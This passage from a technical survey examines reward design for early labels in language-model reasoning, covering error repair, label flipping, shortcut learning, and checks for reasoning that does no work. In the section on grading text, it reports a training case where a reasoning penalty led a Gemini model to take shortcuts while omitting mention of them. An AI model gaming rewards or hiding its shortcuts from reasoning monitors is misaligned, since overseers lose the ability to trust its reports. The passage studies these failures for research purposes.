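| The same steps and the error | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same steps and a replacement for the error | 80 | 1.56% |

Deleting the error made almost no difference, presumably because the model went wrong again; the model needed a better next step. It wrote the replacement steps itself using a reference solution. Without that solution, its replacements led to correct answers only 0.17% of the time. A correct beginning was not enough on problems this hard, although restarts from correct beginnings had solved some previously failed problems in the experiments on rewarding good prefixes.

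Yang, Bai and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on the correct steps plus the replacement, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose by nearly 14 points over the original model. Unlike an early label reward, their method can correct an error anywhere in a solution.

### How often models repair errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured whether earlier errors are more likely to make the final answer wrong. They took correct outputs from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, corrupted one step, and had the model continue from there. The answer became wrong in 33.5% of cases when the corrupted step was a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the halfway point, and 22.5% at three-quarters. Early errors had a larger effect partly because more steps followed them. The answer became wrong in 19.7% of cases when one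 or two steps remained, and in 41.0% when nine or more remained.

Because all the outputs had been correct, these rates are estimates of the gap $a - b$. The gap depended far more on the task than on the position. The rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU's general-knowledge questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The MMLU corruptions included confident assertions of a wrong option, which is close to inserting a wrong label. The rate also varied by model. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 16.8% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

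Experiments that insert errors may overstate how well models recover from their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, added arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 to the reasoning of four models. On GSM8K problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without ever correcting their written reasoning. But when a model's own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was rarely right. Such recoveries made up at most 1.9% of a model's outputs. The model with that rate reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its outputs, so it recovered about one time in nine. This count leaves out mistakes that the models corrected while still reasoning, so overall repair is more common. Even so, a wrong label that the model chose itself is probably harder to overcome than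 an inserted one.

Part of the difficulty is noticing the error, which *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. Even when told where the error was, though, the four models it tested solved fewer than 40% of cases. However, *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,260 outputs and found that reasoning models don't use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

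Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built repair into a process reward model. At every step, it estimates a "break" probability $\alpha$ that sound reasoning becomes unsound, and a "repair" probability $\beta$ that unsound reasoning becomes sound again. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

$$g_t = (1-\alpha)\,g_{t-1} + \beta\,(1-g_{t-1})$$

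Their model predicts new values for each step, but constant values show how quickly the influence of a start can fade. Two outputs, one with a sound start and one with an unsound start, differ after $n$ steps by

$$a - b = (1 - \alpha - \beta)^n$$

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of breaking sound reasoning and no chance of repairing unsound reasoning. After 50 steps, reasoning that started sound has a 61% chance of being sound, and reasoning that started unsound has no chance. If each step also has a 2% chance of repairing unsound reasoning, those chances become 74% and 52%. This small repair rate reduces the advantage of a correct start from 61 percentage points to 22. Lock-in corresponds to a repair rate close to zero.

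When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, their reward model did worse in all four kinds of test, and the average accuracy of a policy trained with it fell from 65.4% to 63.2%. So repair happens often enough that modeling it helps, though this result doesn't measure how often models repair their errors.

### Flipping the labels

*Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about labels. Its models read a description of a scene, such as a man on a ladder above a road, label each phrase in turn as positive, neutral or negative for safety, and then rate the overall risk on a five-level scale. The researchers trained five models with SFT on these labels and ratings. At test time, they replaced the models' own labels with correct or deliberately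 wrong ones and measured the accuracy of the final rating on 705 scenes.

| Labels before the final rating | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Intern 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.9 | 72.6 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| The model's own | 65.1 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 69.8 |
| Positive and negative swapped | 59.7 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 65.1 |
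| All positive | 52.8 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| All negative | 49.4 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| All neutral | 20.3 | 43.7 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| None (models trained on the final rating only) | 68.8 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 70.6 |

Every model's rating was higher with correct labels than with its own, by 5.0 points on average. The models' own labels were right roughly 80% to 85% of the time. If the benefit grows linearly with label accuracy, 10 more points of label accuracy would add about 3 points to the final rating, half as much as in the example with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. This estimate may be too high, because the correct labels came with a human division of the scene into phrases, which may also have helped.

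Swapping positive and negative labels lowered performance by 9.7 points compared with correct labels, less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues point out that nearly 40% of the labels were neutral, so the swap didn't change them, and that some objects can reasonably count either way. A fire hydrant, for example, helps in a fire but also suggests a risk of one. The models could also still read the description. Marking everything as neutral lowered performance far more and led the models to underestimate the risk, because neutral labels hide which phrases are relevant to safety, while swapped labels still mark them.

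In the last row, the models' ratings were 4.1 points better with correct labels than those of models trained without labels, but 0.9 points worse with the models' own labels. The models' labeling errors cancelled the whole benefit of having labels. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias. During SFT, the models saw only correct labels before the final rating, so they were never trained to rate a scene after making a labeling mistake.

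Reinforcement learning may reduce that problem, because the policy trains on its own outputs, including those with wrong labels. The 5 points therefore show that better labels can help, but they don't predict what a label reward would achieve.

### Fewer wrong labels, or less damage from each

A developer can raise $p$, so that the model makes fewer early errors, or raise $b$, so that each error does less damage. In the opening example, answer accuracy rises to 0.87 if $p$ goes from 0.85 to 0.95, or if $p$ stays at 0.85 and $b$ goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

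A label reward trains $p$ but can't directly train $b$, which depends on what the model writes after the label. Only the answer reward reinforces continuations that recover from a wrong label, and it can do so only in rollouts that contain one. A more effective label reward therefore gives the model fewer chances to learn to recover. If $p$ rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the average number of wrong labels in a group of 16 rollouts falls from 2.4 to 0.8, and the share of groups with no wrong label rises from 7% to 44%.

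That matters little as long as wrong labels are rare. But if new kinds of input lower label accuracy by 15 points, the model with better labels falls from 0.87 to 0.78, while the model that recovers better falls only to 0.84. New slang or a new type of scam could lower a moderation system's label accuracy in this way.

Other rewards can train recovery if they give credit for corrections, as *VideoAuto-R1* does and the search system with matching scores does not. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the skill explicitly by teaching a model to write a step that flags an error and then a step that replaces it. Such training can lower $a$ if it makes the model too ready to change its labels, including correct ones. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by writing a convincing explanation for whatever label it began with, which keeps $b$ low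 however much reasoning follows.

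## Tests for shortcuts and for reasoning that does no work

A label reward can rise during training without any improvement in the reasoning when the model learns a *shortcut*, a way to earn the reward without the reasoning developers wanted. The most important shortcuts for early labels are guessing from label frequencies, writing an explanation to fit a label already chosen, and passing an intermediate check without solving the task.

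A model can earn a high label reward by guessing when one label is much more common than the others. If 80% of the comments in a training set are violations, a model that always writes *violation* earns 80% of the label reward regardless of what the comments contain. GRPO can leave the model stuck on that answer, because a group of 8 rollouts with the same label gives no signal, even if the label is wrong. If the model still writes *no violation* 2% of the time, only about 15% of the groups for harmless comments contain a correct label to learn from.

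In label-first output, the model chooses a label before it writes the explanation. This becomes a problem when people rely on the explanation to catch mistakes, or when the model answers again at the end and the reasoning never changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues required the first and last answers to match in their search system, which encourages the model to keep its first answer.

A model can pass an intermediate check trivially, as the small model did when it learned to use its tags while its arithmetic collapsed. This can also happen when the check covers a real step of the solution.

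### A rewarded step that replaced the task

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used a scheduling puzzle in which the model must pick the largest set of non-overlapping activities from a list with start and end times. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time, then take each one in order if it doesn't overlap with the last one taken. In one example, the sorted list is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the best schedule is 5, 2, 4.

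Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO under a different reward. One reward depended only on the number of activities in the schedule, which is 3 in the example. Another required the exact schedule. A third gave partial credit for the share of the schedule that was correct before the first mistake, minus 0.1 if the length was wrong. Under that reward, 5, 1, 4 earns 0.33 and 5, 2 earns 0.57.

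The first two columns below show how often the most common answer among 256 samples was right. The last column shows how often the model correctly sorted the list it wrote before the schedule.

| Reward | Right number | Right schedule | Correctly sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24% | 0.4% | 0.17% |
| Number only | 68% | 34% | 0.43% |
| Exact schedule | 74% | 72% | 2.01% |
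| Partial schedule | 75% | 71% | 1.85% |

Rewarding correct schedules improved the schedules greatly but hardly improved the sorting step. Under the sorting measure, one misplaced activity makes the whole list wrong, even if that activity doesn't belong in the schedule. A more lenient measure, the share of the list in the right relative order, rose from 25% to 52% with the exact-schedule reward. Still, a model that usually finds the right schedule after writing a wrongly sorted list can't be following the procedure as written.

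Alam and Rastogi then rewarded only the sorted list. Accuracy fell to almost zero, because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer and never removed the overlapping activities. When they rewarded the number, the schedule and the sorting equally, accuracy returned to about the level reached with the schedule reward, but sorting on the test problems was no better than before.

Starting with the sorting reward and later switching to a reward for the right number didn't help either. After 10 updates on sorting, the model could still learn from the new reward, but after 30 it failed to improve even on its training problems. A likely reason is that nearly every rollout now ended with the sorted list, so whole groups were wrong and GRPO had nothing to learn from.

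The second puzzle was to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers, skipping any that don't fit. When the reward depended only on the length of the sequence, the model dropped its reasoning within a few updates, much as explanations shrank in *GenCLS++* and in the meme detector. A small bonus for writing reasoning kept the outputs long, but the model still rarely found the correct sequence. Rewarding the sequence itself raised the share of correct sequences from about 8% to 40–42%.

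Alam and Rastogi conclude that training mostly strengthened heuristics on this puzzle. Their evidence is that a simple statistical model could predict the trained models' answers from features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. But some of those features come from a standard algorithm for solving the puzzle, so the statistical model would also predict the answers of a model that solved it properly. The scheduling results are better evidence of a shortcut, although they come mainly from one 7-billion-parameter model.

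### How much the answer depends on the reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of whether a model's reasoning contributes to its answer.

*Causal importance* measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, makes the model answer immediately, and records $p_k$, the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. It then compares each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after all the reasoning:

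$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the reasoning, the score is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, the score is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

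*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning points to an answer on its own. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers the question twice, once with the question and the reasoning and once with the reasoning alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

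An explanation can score high on sufficiency but have no causal importance. Suppose the moderation model writes *violation* and then explains that the comment tells a stranger that the writer knows the address. GPT-4o-mini could probably infer the verdict from the explanation, so sufficiency would be high. But the explanation did not affect the verdict, because the verdict came first.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, with the reasoning before the answer and a reward only for the answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Leaving out the early label and rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't prevent reasoning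 from losing its effect on the answer.

They also trained models with the same settings to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were 5 points less accurate on average than the models that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This supports using the two measures to identify tasks where reasoning is useful.

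One remedy was a little SFT before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out the steps as if teaching a student. The SFT used only these steps, without the final answers. The scores below were measured at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
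|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of examples. The examples taught the model both a method and a habit of using its reasoning, so the gain may come from either.

The other remedy, which used no worked examples, was to add one of the two measures to the reward. This raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the outputs after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

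A reward for causal importance would conflict with an early label that contains the answer. The causal importance score is highest when the answer stays undecided until late in the reasoning, but such a label makes the final answer predictable before the reasoning starts. The conflict is smaller if the label states an intermediate property that doesn't determine the answer.

### Training the reasoning but not the answer

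Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tried to block guessing by changing which tokens the model learns from. They had no correct labels, so they based the reward on agreement among the rollouts. The usual method is majority voting, which rewards a rollout for giving the group's most common answer. A model can increase that reward by giving common answers more often, whether or not they are right. In their experiments with majority voting, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and the models eventually gave the same answer to every problem in a batch.

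OM-GRPO masks the answer tokens, so the reward changes only the reasoning and the format. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15, the graded vote gives a reward of 0.625 for each 12 and 0.375 for each 15. The full method also adds votes from comparisons between pairs of rollouts.

Over nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% with OM-GRPO, 41.4% with majority voting and 43.9% with a reward for correct answers. The majority-voting score is generous, because Ye and colleagues took it from the best checkpoint of runs that later collapsed. Removing only the mask from OM-GRPO lowered its average to 42.2% and caused the same collapse. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual update was safe, but with half the model slowly got worse, and with three-quarters it collapsed quickly.

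The same mask would be useless for an early label, because it would hide the only part of the output that the label's reward can train. Developers with correct labels may not need the mask, since the model rewarded for correct answers did well without it. The mask also can't prevent guessing entirely, because a model could still learn to write reasoning that always leads to the most common label.

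### Rewarding reasoning that fits the label

*ADReasoner* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the label. The model takes audio of a person describing a picture, reasons about cues such as pauses and coherence, and then labels the speaker as having Alzheimer's disease or not. A separate classifier receives only the reasoning and estimates the probability that it supports the model's label. This probability has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, compared with 0.50 for a correct label.

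| Training | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency reward | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| With the consistency reward from the start | 90.4% | 80.4% |
| With the consistency reward phased in | 90.9% | 81.1% |

Consistency improved by more than 4 points. Accuracy differed by less than one recording out of the 109 in the test set, so there is no sign that greater consistency made the diagnoses more accurate. The reward also appears to have used the same consistency score, so some of the improvement may come from phrasing that is easy for the classifier to recognize.

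The consistency reward doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is correct. A wrong diagnosis earns the full reward if the reasoning clearly supports it. A model that reasons first can fix a mismatch by changing the label. But if it writes the label first, it can earn the reward only by writing an explanation that supports that label, so the reward would train it to justify labels it has already chosen, including wrong ones.

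### Swapping the answer and the explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues tested explanations by changing their position. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about images and give a short explanation either before or after the answer. They used prompting and supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning.

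One study measured how often a model gave the same answer when it wrote its explanation before the answer as when it wrote it after, and treated large differences as a sign that the explanations don't reflect how the model reaches its answers. That interpretation is doubtful, because if an explanation helps the model reach an answer, writing it first should change some answers. We would also expect perfect agreement from a model that ignores its explanations.

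In one test that clearly shows the problem, the model sees a caption and two nearly matching images and has to pick the image that fits. Each caption pair produces one case where the first image is right and one where the second is right, so a model that guesses averages 50% across the two.

| Model and order | First image is right | Second image is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, explanation first | 71.5% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
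| Qwen-VL, answer first | 42.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA, explanation first | 94.7% | 0.8% | 47.8% |
| LLaVA, answer first | 95.0% | 0.8% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA after SFT, explanation first | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA after SFT, answer first | 39.0% | 65.0% | 52.0% |

Before SFT, LLaVA nearly always picked the first image. Its answers agreed across the two orders in 94.6% of the cases where the first image was right and 98.7% of those where the second was, even though it was only guessing. SFT removed most of this shortcut but left accuracy close to chance, so the model still had not learned the task. For Qwen-VL, answering first mainly shifted its preference toward the second image and hardly changed the average.

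The order did matter on another test, where the model judges whether an image contradicts a sentence. Before SFT, Qwen-VL's F1 score on contradictions was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. After SFT on examples in both orders, it scored 87.4 when it explained first and 88.4 when it answered first. As in other experiments on order, training removed much of the benefit of reasoning first.

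A right answer can also come with an explanation that contradicts it. When asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, LLaVA after SFT correctly answered "air traffic", but then explained that they were passenger shuttles.

### Grading a label and grading the text

A program can grade a label without looking at the reasoning. A reward or penalty for the reasoning itself has to depend on its text, which a model can change without changing its behavior.

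*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone checking the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

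In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not generalize, but the direction of the change is consistent with how the policy gradient works. Leaving out a sentence that reveals the shortcut avoids the penalty just as well as giving up the shortcut, and may be much easier to learn.

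Rewarding a separate label creates less of this pressure. If the label comes first, rewording the explanation doesn't change the reward on average. If the label comes after the reasoning, two texts that lead to the same label get the same reward, regardless of what they reveal. In both cases, training on the label could still have side effects through shared weights.

This protection disappears if developers also grade the explanation, as the consistency reward does. Liu and colleagues also rewarded reasoning that resembled a reference explanation. When wrong diagnoses in a group earned more of this reward than right ones, they reduced the reward for every rollout in that group. Causal importance is harder to satisfy with wording alone, because it depends on how the answer changes when a program cuts the text. But it still rewards the reasoning, and a model might learn to state its conclusion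 only at the end.

### Checks for a label-first model

Four checks can reveal these shortcuts in a model that writes its label first. None requires access to the model's internal state.

To test whether the model just copies its first label in the three-part layout, a developer can replace that label with its opposite and let the model continue. Suppose the final answer is right on 90% of comments after a correct label. If it is right on only 5% of the same comments after a wrong label, the model is mostly copying. If it is right on 80%, the model can either correct the label through its reasoning or ignores the label altogether. When the label is an intermediate property, such as which rule a comment breaks, the final answer should depend on it to some extent, because a different broken rule may call for a different action.

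Flipping the label is still useful when the output ends with the explanation and there is no second answer to measure. Human reviewers can read explanations written after correct and flipped labels without knowing which is which. If both kinds convince them equally often, the explanations won't help a moderator find the model's mistakes. This check can make the model look better than it is, because the model may defend its own wrong labels more persistently than inserted ones.

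One test is to delete the text between the first label and the final answer to see whether the answer depends on it. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the model may be unprepared for the shorter format. Training a second model without reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids that problem. It is also the only useful version of the test when the explanation comes after the answer. If the second model is just as accurate, the explanations don't improve accuracy, although people may still want them for other reasons.

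**Balanced classes.** A model that always writes *violation* gets only 50% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. Macro-F1 also penalizes this shortcut without requiring a new test set. On a set with 80% violations, the same model would score only 0.44.

Developers can compensate for a rare class in the training data by showing the model more comments from that class, or by increasing the advantages for those comments after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Either change can make the model overestimate how common the class is, which matters to operators who set thresholds on its probabilities. Larger rewards for correct labels in the rare class don't help if the label is the only reward, because all the rollouts for a comment share the same correct label, and standard GRPO cancels the increase when it divides by the standard deviation.

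**Test cases where the usual cue misleads.** Balanced classes don't stop a model from relying on a surface feature. If most threats in the training data mention a home, the model may treat any mention of a door as a violation. Developers can write pairs of comments that share the cue but need different labels:

- "Nice street. I walk past your door every evening." (*violation*)
- "I walk past your door every evening, so I can water the plants while you're away." (*no violation*)

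They also need threats that don't mention a home at all, because a model that relies on the cue would miss those.

Counting a pair as solved only if both labels are right makes the result easier to interpret. A model that relies entirely on the shared cue gives both comments the same label, so it gets half the labels right but solves no pairs. In the image test, LLaVA was right in about 48% of cases before SFT but could have solved at most 0.8% of the pairs.
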